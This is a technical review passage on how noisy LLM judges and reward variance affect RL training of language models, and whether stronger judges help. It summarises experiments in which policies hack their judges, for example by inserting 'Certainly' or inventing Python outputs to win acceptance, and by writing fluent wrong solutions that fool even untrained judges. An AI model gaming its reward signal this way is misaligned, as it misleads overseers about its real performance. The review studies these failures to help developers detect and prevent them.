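An experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, also in the review, gives the best evidence that false contrasts do damage. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.8 against 0.7 with 15% of groups reversed. The scattered errors probably hurt more because reversing one reward in a uniform group creates a contrast between equally good answers, while reversing the whole group leaves it uniform.

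If the judge's error rates are known, subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by $J$ gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward. But Cai and colleagues show that GRPO's normalisation, which also subtracts and divides, cancels this correction exactly. They had to bypass the normalisation and use the corrected values directly as advantages.

### What to do when groups go uniform

Many prompts are too easy or too hard to give a contrast even with a perfect judge. Bay and Yearick calculated how common this is from Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. If the attempts were sampled in groups of eight, 44% of the groups would be uniform. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none.

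**Harder prompts** address the cause when the policy has mastered its training set. Moving from prompts with $p = 0.95$ to prompts with $p = 0.5$ cuts the perfect judge's share of uniform groups from 66% to under 1%. Each answer also becomes more informative. In the simplest model, with one adjustable parameter per prompt, the expected gradient before division by the standard deviation is proportional to $J\,p(1-p)$. For the noisy judge, with $J = 0.6$, that product is 0.029 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.15 at $p = 0.5$. Its $J$ on the harder prompts could therefore fall to about 0.11 before they gave a smaller expected gradient than the easier ones.

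Judges get worse on hard prompts, sometimes much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without reference answers that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. The policy trained on these problems with the judge's rewards scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one rewarded from the answer key. Training on the full problem set had given 76.8% and 76.9%, respectively. Training on problems that are too hard may therefore lower scores even when the rewards are correct, though Agnihotri and Kapoor treat gaps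 of one or two points as unresolved.

**Dynamic sampling** replaces uniform groups instead of trying to prevent them. *DAPO* (2025) introduced an open-source training system of the same name that samples more prompts than the batch needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. The system reached the same performance in fewer training steps with dynamic sampling than without it.

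Training steps leave out the discarded answers, however. If the trainer instead stays with one prompt until it has both a right and a wrong answer, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

which is 3 at $p = 0.5$, 20 at $p = 0.95$ and 100 at $p = 0.99$. Moving on to other prompts, as DAPO does, avoids the extreme cases. With 44% of groups uniform, as on Big-Math, filling a batch would take about 1.8 times as many answers.

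*MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on training models to assess image quality, measured the effects of dynamic sampling. Under plain GRPO, 15.75% of groups were uniform. Dynamic sampling removed them all and raised the average correlation with reference scores by 0.006 to 0.008. It needed 1.866 times as many sampled answers and increased training time per epoch by about 39.5%, from 0.81 to 1.13 hours. Replacing only the uniform groups should have taken about 1.2 times as many answers; the procedure also resampled groups with low variance, which may account for the rest. The researchers kept plain GRPO because they could not spare the extra time.

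The evidence on how dynamic sampling affects the final policy is mixed. In *LightningRL* (2026), which trained diffusion language models to be both accurate and fast, runs without dynamic sampling learned more slowly, levelled off lower and eventually collapsed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held the policy back after accuracy peaked at around step 75. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO keeps or discards each group of answers whole, so the cause remains unclear.

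Dynamic sampling selects groups whose verdicts differ, and a noisy judge's verdicts can differ even when the answers are all right or all wrong. For the judge with TPR 0.8 and FPR 0.2, 63% of the groups kept at $p = 0.95$ consist entirely of right answers, rising to 91% at $p = 0.99$. Dynamic sampling is therefore safest with an accurate judge, and a team using a weaker one would do better to retire mastered prompts than to keep sampling them until the verdicts disagree.

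**Larger groups** are more likely to include a rare wrong answer. At $p = 0.95$ with a perfect judge, 44% of groups of 16 are uniform, compared with 19% of groups of 32 and 4% of groups of 64. A group of 64 requires eight times as much sampling and judging as a group of eight. Bay and Yearick calculated the group size at which GRPO's expected update reaches 95% of its value in a very large group. This size is 11 at $p = 0.5$ and 69 at $p = 0.95$, so using one large size for all prompts is wasteful. On Big-Math, even groups of 64 would leave 17% uniform, and no group size helps with a problem that the policy always or never solves. Group size also doesn't change the share of reward variance that reflects correctness, although averaging over more answers reduces the noise.

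**Finer scores** can break ties. Zhang and colleagues' 0-to-10 ratings did so, but they helped reliably only with the stronger judge. When every attempt in a group failed, Agnihotri and Kapoor gave partial credit based on how much of the solution came before the first error. Adding this partial credit to the answer key on the hard problems raised the MATH-500 score from 75.3% to 75.7%, a gain too small to be evidence that it helps.

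The drawback of a finer score is that it may measure something other than quality. LightningRL's reward combined accuracy with speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, the rewards differed only by speed, and according to the paper this often led to reward hacking. A graded score can always separate answers that are equally good, so its variance has to be checked against the true reward.

### When the policy can change the error rates

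The derivation treated TPR and FPR as constants. If the judge's mistakes depend on features of the answer that the policy can control, both rates change as the policy learns, and the gradient gains two terms:

$$\nabla q = J\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\nabla\text{FPR}.$$

The middle term rewards the policy for putting right answers into a form that the judge recognises, which is usually harmless. The last term rewards wrong answers that the judge accepts, and its weight is largest on prompts that the policy usually fails. Suppose 30% of answers are right and the judge again has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Raising the share of right answers by one percentage point adds 0.006 to the average reward, while raising the FPR by one point adds 0.007. Training will therefore favour fooling the judge if that is easier than solving the problem.

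In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues produced this failure in a controlled setting. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers and added errors of their choosing to a checker that had the right answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting right answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the policies learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, and learning stalled.

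Other errors had worse effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound reasoning and levelled off at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% under clean training. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, because a trigger that was rare at first could still cause collapse. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

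Errors that depend on the answer can make a model worse even when $J$ is positive for every type of answer. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, so $J$ was 0.75 or 0.35. Training lowered average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With their corrections, accuracy after training was between 31% and 32%, but part of that improvement may come from dropping GRPO's normalisation.

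Many judges make mistakes that are harder for the policy to learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies from three model families against existing sets of program tests that let some faulty programs through. On average the tests still separated right from wrong, so $J$ was positive, and false positives did not grow as a share of the policies' output. In one family that share fell slightly. This average does not show that close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a check of the tests before training could have identified.

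## Checking how far the reward separates the policy's own answers

Error rates suit a judge that only accepts or rejects. Many judges give scores instead, and developers usually rate them by accuracy, which can mislead on its own. When Lee and colleagues compared two judge prompts, the preference model with the higher accuracy trained the worse policy. Chen and colleagues gave this kind of result a name in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), and Ivison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2025) also observed that more accurate preference models did not always train stronger policies. (Most of this literature calls a preference model a reward model.)

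In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation. A reward can rank every answer correctly and still give the policy very little to learn from if the answers the policy usually writes get nearly equal scores.

### Ranking answers and separating them

For a given prompt $x$, Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward $r$ puts in the same order as the true reward. Only the order counts. Reward variance measures the distance between scores, and it weights each answer by how likely the policy $\pi$ is to write it:

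$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\bigl[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\bigr].$$

Imagine a policy that can give only three answers to a prompt and starts by giving each a third of the time. It has one adjustable number per answer, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Ordinary policy gradient training, with no division by the standard deviation, changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

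$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. From this we can work out how quickly the true reward starts to rise under different judges.

| Reward used for training | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.107 | 1 |
| Compressed judge | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 1/40 |
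| Misranking judge | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.116 | 3/4 |

The compressed judge ranks every answer correctly, but it trains the policy at a fortieth of full speed. The misranking judge swaps the top two answers but scores the worst one clearly lower, so the policy improves 30 times faster than with the compressed judge.

This advantage does not last. If training continued indefinitely, the policy trained with the misranking judge would settle on answer 2, whose true reward of 0.5 equals the policy's starting average. The policy trained with the compressed judge would eventually settle on answer 1.

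### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any language model that picks its tokens from a softmax distribution, as nearly all do. Suppose we want the average true reward on some prompt to rise by a fixed amount. The theorem puts the training time needed at no less than a constant times

$$\Bigl(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Bigr)^{-1/3},$$

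with the variance taken at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The accuracy of the reward does not appear in the bound. For policies with one logit per answer, the exponent in the corresponding bound is −1/2, which matches the example above: the compressed judge has 1,600 times less variance than the true reward and is 40 times slower.

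The reason is in the formula for the logits, where each answer's push is its probability times its reward's distance from the average. If the variance is low, the answers that the policy often writes all have rewards close to the average, and any answer with a reward far from the average must be rare. Either way, the product is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives also shrink when the variance is low, so the gradient can't grow quickly and the policy stays near its starting point for a long time.

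The bound guarantees slow training when variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee that training will be fast or that it will raise the true reward.

Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy with one logit per answer, a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while an almost wholly inaccurate one can improve it quickly. The inaccurate reward gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others and ranks the others backwards. With 100 possible answers, it gets at most 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%, and the policy still moves to the good answer. The time this takes is at most proportional to one over that answer's starting probability, so the policy must already write it now and then for the improvement to be quick.

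These are existence results, proved with rewards constructed for the proofs. Razin and colleagues show that both fast and slow rewards exist at almost every level of accuracy, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate judges.

Theorem 3 shows that how quickly a policy learns from a reward depends on which answers the policy already tends to write. Suppose two rewards each favour a different good answer and score everything else equally low. A policy that often writes the answer favoured by the first reward will learn quickly from it, but will learn almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all its answers the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the answer favoured by the second reward, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. Reward variance therefore depends on both the judge and the policy, so no benchmark that scores judges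 on a fixed set of answers can measure it.

### The main experiment

To test this, Razin and colleagues needed rewards that differed in both variance and accuracy. They used ArmoRM, an existing preference model, as the true reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model they had first fine-tuned on example answers. They then trained five preference models on pairs of answers labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy itself (on-policy) rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

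For a sixth reward, the researchers multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking intact but almost erased the differences between scores.

A model that scores from 0 to 100 has more variance than one that scores from 0 to 1 simply because of its scale, so the researchers normalised each model's rewards. They sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, then shifted and scaled the 5,000 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is then 1, so the average variance within prompts is roughly the share of the total that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and doesn't help training, because the algorithm only compares answers to the same prompt.

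| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

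Of the five trained models, the one that did worst on the policy's own answers also separated them least. It did best on other models' answers, so someone choosing by a fixed benchmark would have picked it.

Razin and colleagues trained the policy three times with each reward, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on a preference model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

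The researchers also calculated how well each property of a reward predicted the rise in true reward after one epoch, which in their software covers half the training prompts. For the 2.8B policy, the correlation was 0.834 for reward variance and −0.283 for on-policy accuracy. It was highest, at 0.940, for a simple average of variance and accuracy (itself the mean of the on-policy and UltraFeedback figures). Variance did less well on its own when they repeated the experiment with a 1B policy:

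| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance averaged with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards scaled to equal average variance within prompts | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, policy first fine-tuned on the preference models' training data | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

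Each coefficient appears to be computed from only six rewards, so none is precise. One of the six is the compressed reward, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but train slowly, and it lowers the accuracy correlations. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy and improvement are not always negatively related. Still, the combined measure predicted improvement better than variance or accuracy alone in all five experiments, and by a wide margin in three of the four with a 1B policy. In the last row, the five trained models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so variance was of little use for predicting improvement.

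Which reward looks best depends on how long training runs. With more training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the preference models than under the accurate rewards, and Razin and colleagues warn that it may fall through reward hacking. They also found that accurate rewards usually led to less drift. At the same level of true reward, the policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward had moved less from where it started. A team with a fixed compute budget may do better with the high-variance reward, while a team that wants to keep the policy close to its reference copy has reason to prefer the accurate reward.

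The "true" reward was itself a preference model, so the experiment doesn't establish how any of these policies would fare with people.

### Whether GRPO removes the problem

Theorem 1 applies to training on the plain average reward. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes compression. If a group contains each of the three answers from the example once, both the true reward and the compressed judge give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while the misranking judge gives +0.39, +0.98 and −1.37. This removes the fortyfold penalty, and the compressed judge now improves the policy about 39% faster than the misranking one. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only the ranking, because the higher score gets +1 and the lower −1 however small the gap.

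By this reasoning, GRPO should largely fix the problem with the compressed reward in the main experiment, since that reward still orders the answers perfectly. Razin and colleagues did not test this. Their GRPO runs used four public preference models with three 1B policies, and the results show little benefit from higher variance. For Pythia-1B, two of the preference models had the same on-policy accuracy, 70.0%. The one with a variance of 0.405 raised the true reward by 0.131, and the one with a variance of 0.528 raised it by only 0.067. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, one preference model had led by 0.040 under RLOO, but under GRPO all four finished between 0.274 and 0.290, within the variation between runs. We would expect this if GRPO cancels differences in spread, though four rewards and three small policies are too few to be sure.

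The division cannot restore information that the scores have lost. If the compressed judge must answer on a scale from 0 to 10, it gives all three answers a 5, and the group is uniform. Noise also limits what the division can recover. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 is added each time the judge scores an answer. If the rewards were spread as widely as the true ones, with a variance of 0.107, differences between the answers would still account for over 99% of the variance in scores. For the compressed judge, they would account for only 14%, and GRPO would also enlarge the other 86%, which is noise.

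The division also does not help with a good answer that the policy almost never writes. If the policy writes that answer 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups of eight samples would contain it.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so raw variance matters less than how much of it reflects real differences in answer quality. With RLOO, or with GRPO without that division, raw variance also matters.

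### Benchmark scores and training value

Razin and colleagues chose their four public preference models for their different scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of ranked answers: 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. They used each to train six policies of 1B to 3B parameters with RLOO. The model that scored 90.9 gave the largest average rise in true reward for four of the six policies, though its lead was sometimes smaller than the variation between runs. The benchmark was a fair guide here, but for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the model that scored 74.5 did best.

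The lowest scorer shows the risk of relying on variance. It had the highest variance for all six policies, and its own reward rose the most every time. But its on-policy accuracy was 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. It never gave the largest rise in true reward, and for four policies it gave the smallest.

Benchmarks mislead partly because they test a different use of the reward from training. If the judge only has to pick the best of several finished answers, only the ranking matters, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is then always optimal. The compressed reward would therefore always pick the best answer.

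More recently, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system for collecting preference data cheaply. The researchers considered two sources of labels: Qwen3-235B, a large language model that scored answers on four qualities, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller preference model. The Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench 2, but in early experiments policies trained on its labels were significantly worse, so the researchers kept the Qwen judge. They didn't report how much worse. Low reward variance can't be the explanation, because they trained with methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses only which answer won in each labelled pair. The Skywork model probably made mistakes on these answers that the benchmark didn't test for.

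Their main results do suggest that contrast matters for DPO too. One method paired two strong answers, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5. Another paired a strong answer with a weak one, with average scores of 4.75 and 1.97. Training on the first set of pairs raised the average over four benchmarks by 0.023, and training on the second raised it by 0.127, even though the preferred answers in the second set scored slightly lower.

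Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though some do far more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group as Razin's paper, works out which mistakes matter. A wrong score for an answer that the policy hardly ever writes has almost no effect. A wrong score below the policy's average reward is also usually harmless unless the answer is in fact the best one, because training already makes that answer less likely. The dangerous mistake is a high score for a bad answer that the policy writes often.

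Shang and colleagues also found that one kind of mistake helps. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 50% of the time and a worthless one (0) the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.31. The logit formula gives a push of $0.01 \times 0.69 = 0.007$ on the excellent answer and $0.5 \times 0.29 = 0.145$ on the mediocre one, about 21 times as large. The policy comes to write mostly mediocre answers, its reward variance collapses, and progress stalls.

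Now suppose the judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0. The average falls to 0.01, the push on the excellent answer rises to 0.010, and the push on the mediocre answer turns slightly negative. This judge is less accurate and its initial variance is about a tenth as large, yet it can lead to a better policy. Shang and colleagues prove that the stall can last arbitrarily long, though in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients.

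They show that, as a result, giving partial credit can hold training back when the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also adjusted the accuracy measure for how harmful each mistake would be. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did. The correlations were sometimes still weak, though, and no measure taken before training can yet replace a short training run.

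### Widening the spread

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 but adds no information. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling the rewards did not change the pattern of results. They suspect that when the variance is low, noise dominates the estimated gradient, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal.

*ReDit* (2025) cites their theorem to justify adding random noise to discrete rewards while keeping the expected reward the same, and reports faster training and better policies. The theorem gives this little support, because it concerns differences between the rewards of different answers and assumes an exact gradient, in which independent noise cancels out. If the improvement holds up, it needs another explanation, such as more exploration early in training.

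Useful spread in the scores comes from capturing distinctions that the judge can already make. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the scores from 1 to 5, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of using the most likely score. Direct RLAIF does much the same. This change raised the Qwen judge's result on RewardBench 2 from 69.8% to 74.4%.

Direct comparison can recover even more. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 was asked which of the two answers was better, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often tell apart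 answers it had scored equally. The paper tested selection among finished answers, not training, and found smaller benefits in some stricter tests with four candidates. Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers also takes 28 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes eight.

Razin and colleagues suggest training preference models to leave wider margins between answers' scores. They also point out that using several models makes it less likely that all of them give flat scores at once.

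### Running the check

The check needs the current policy's answers to prompts from its training set. A sample of 500 prompts with 10 answers each, as Razin and colleagues used, is a reasonable size. The judge should score the answers with the same instructions and output format it will use in training, since both affect how often answers tie.

The next step is to normalise the 5,000 scores together and calculate the variance within each prompt. The average of these variances is comparable across judges, but it can hide large differences between prompts. The compressed reward averaged 0.111 because half the prompts had a variance of about 0.22 and the other half had almost none. The share of prompts with almost no variance should therefore be reported with the average.

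If the judge gives the same answer different scores on different calls, it should score a sample of the answers twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance due to noise. If the variance within prompts is 0.30 and 0.12 of that is noise, the remaining 0.18 is the variance due to the judge separating the answers.

Measuring accuracy requires labels from people, an answer key or another source that the team trusts more than the judge. Each labelled pair must be two answers by the policy to the same prompt. Agreement pooled over all prompts overstates how well a judge separates such answers, because much of it comes from recognising that some prompts get better answers than others. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 within prompts, and 74% of their variance lay between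 prompts. Labels are the main expense, and even a few hundred give an imprecise estimate. With 400 pairs from different prompts, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish reliably between most of the preference models that Razin and colleagues trained.

It is better to read the two figures side by side than to average them. Razin and colleagues' average predicted well, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of units, and a judge can score well on it through variance alone. When accuracy is high but the spread is small, the remedy is a finer form of verdict or prompts on which the policy's answers differ more. Wide spread with low accuracy is more dangerous, because the judge's reward will climb quickly while the true reward may not, and more training makes the problem worse. Both figures also go out of date as the policy changes, so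 a judge that passed at the start of a run needs checking again on the policy's newer answers.

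## Deciding whether a stronger judge is worth having

When a judge ranks the policy's answers badly or gives them nearly equal scores, the obvious remedy is a stronger model. A stronger judge usually costs more per answer, so a team has to ask how much it would help early in training and how long its reward would keep tracking the true reward once the policy adapts to it.

### What a stronger judge adds at the start

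In early 2024, many open-source developers fine-tuned a base model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) examines whether the feedback itself improved the models or only made up for weak demonstrations.

The researchers trained several base models on the same set of prompts in two ways. For RLAIF, they first fine-tuned the model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. On the rest, GPT-4 or Claude chose between an answer by the fine-tuned model and one by GPT-3.5, and they trained the model on those choices with DPO. The alternative was to fine-tune the base model, without a judge, on answers that GPT-4 or Claude had written to all the prompts. The model that judged during training also evaluated the results, using the same instructions,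 which should have favoured RLAIF.

AI feedback raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points in some cases, compared with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 demonstrations. But fine-tuning on GPT-4 demonstrations matched or beat AI feedback for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also served as the judge, AI feedback added little or nothing. AI feedback clearly beat supervised fine-tuning only when the base model was strong and the judge was stronger than the model that wrote the demonstrations.

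Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, but Mistral 7B gained a lot. To find out why, Sharma and colleagues trained each model on the pairs of answers collected for the other. Llama's win rate was 47.6% on Mistral's pairs and 45.0% on its own, while Mistral's was 68.5% on Llama's pairs and 71.1% on its own. Most of the difference in win rate therefore came from the base model rather than the answers it was trained on.

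A simulation with 100 possible answers suggests why imitating a strong model can work better than learning from a judge's comparisons. The strong model's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Even with labels based on the true reward, a policy trained on comparisons of its own answers did worse than one that copied the strong model, because it rarely wrote a good answer for the judge to prefer.

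These experiments used older models and labels collected once, before training. In more recent work, the judge evaluates new answers throughout training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories using Qwen3 judges of 0.6B to 14B parameters. They rated the stories with a separate 32B model they had trained to predict Reddit votes. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B judge with a larger one still improved the ratings, at least for judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 27B judge to train a 1.7B policy, which gained 4 to 7 points over both the starting model and a policy trained on random rewards. They ran the experiment once and note that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy.

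So a judge more capable than the policy can help. Neither result shows whether it helps more than training the policy to imitate the strong model's own answers. Comparing the two takes little compute, because the strong model has to answer each prompt only once.

### How long the reward keeps tracking the truth

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast and how far policies learn to exploit a frozen judge, one that doesn't change during training. The policies were Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Wang first fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After this fine-tuning, the smaller model solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger model solved 61%.

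The eight judges had between 0.6B and 8B parameters. Each saw a problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, and judged whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated version of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Wang trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, without a penalty for drifting from the reference copy. He ran each of 12 combinations of policy and judge, which he calls cells, with two to four random seeds.

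In all 11 cells where Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted more of the policy's answers to held-out problems after training than before. Average accuracy on those problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any cell. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, for example, the acceptance rate for the 0.5B policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

To check that the training recipe could work, Wang repeated it with rewards from the answer key. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), slightly more than its best average gain under a judge, 0.037. Wang ran no test that would rule out modest gains from judges. The 0.5B policy gained only 0.022 from the answer key, which is within the noise, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence about them. Its losses are more informative, because it still solved 32% of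 the problems after 150 steps with the answer key but only 9% and 2% with the two weakest judges.

Some of these runs looked successful when measured by the accuracy of sampled answers, which can rise even when the judge is useless. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 percentage points. When Wang instead took the likeliest token at every step (greedy decoding), the gain was only 3.5 points, which was within the noise. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. This isn't a sign of hacking, because it also happened early in training with the answer key.

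For each cell Wang set an acceptance threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it. The results for the 0.5B policy were:

| Judge | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 (0.33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
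| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

A false-positive rate of 0.99 limits $J$, the difference between the true- and false-positive rates, to 0.01. At that threshold, the two smallest judges no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The best judge in the table still rejected about half of the wrong answers, but it only kept the policy from getting worse.

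The larger judge in each family held up better. Size was a poor guide across families. The three judges with 7B or 8B parameters finished at 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89, although two of them, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had looked almost identical at the start.

Most of the accepted errors that Wang read were fluent solutions that set the problem up wrongly or made arithmetic mistakes, so the policies needed no special trick to pass. Errors of this kind can also fool judges that the policy never trained against. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on its answers to GSM8K problems. The policy had to answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy near 20%, while the rate at which it approved its own answers rose from 72% to 94%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and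 77% afterwards. Moving to a larger judge after the policy has learned to mislead a smaller one may therefore recover only part of the signal.

### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Stronger judges were harder to fool. This could be because only the judge's own quality matters, or because hacking depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. Wang traces the second view partly to a 2026 debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge was weaker than the policy. If the second view is right, developers have to budget for a better judge each time they train a better policy.

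Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one at the start of training. He measured the depth of hacking as

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge later comes to accept, where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate at the start. For the 0.5B policy, $h$ averaged 0.37 over steps 101 to 150 with the 7B Qwen judge and 0.98 with the 1.5B one. Across the 12 cells, the correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

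For the judge's lead over a policy of accuracy $a$, he used

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Two comparisons that Wang chose before running the middle-sized judge count against the gap explanation. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5B policy, while the 7B judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5B policy. If this gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, its $h$ reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. In the other comparison, $h$ reached 0.5 after 19 steps for a judge with a lead of 1.76 and after 37 steps for one with a lead of 0.99.

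Two comparisons cannot show which explanation is right, and neither can the full set of 12 cells. The second term in the formula is the same for every cell with the same policy, so ranking the judges by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by gap, both among the seven cells with the 0.5B policy and among the five with the 1.5B policy. Only a comparison between the two policies can distinguish the explanations. Depth correlated less strongly with the gap (−0.30) than with AUC (−0.69), but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats cells that share a judge or a policy as independent.

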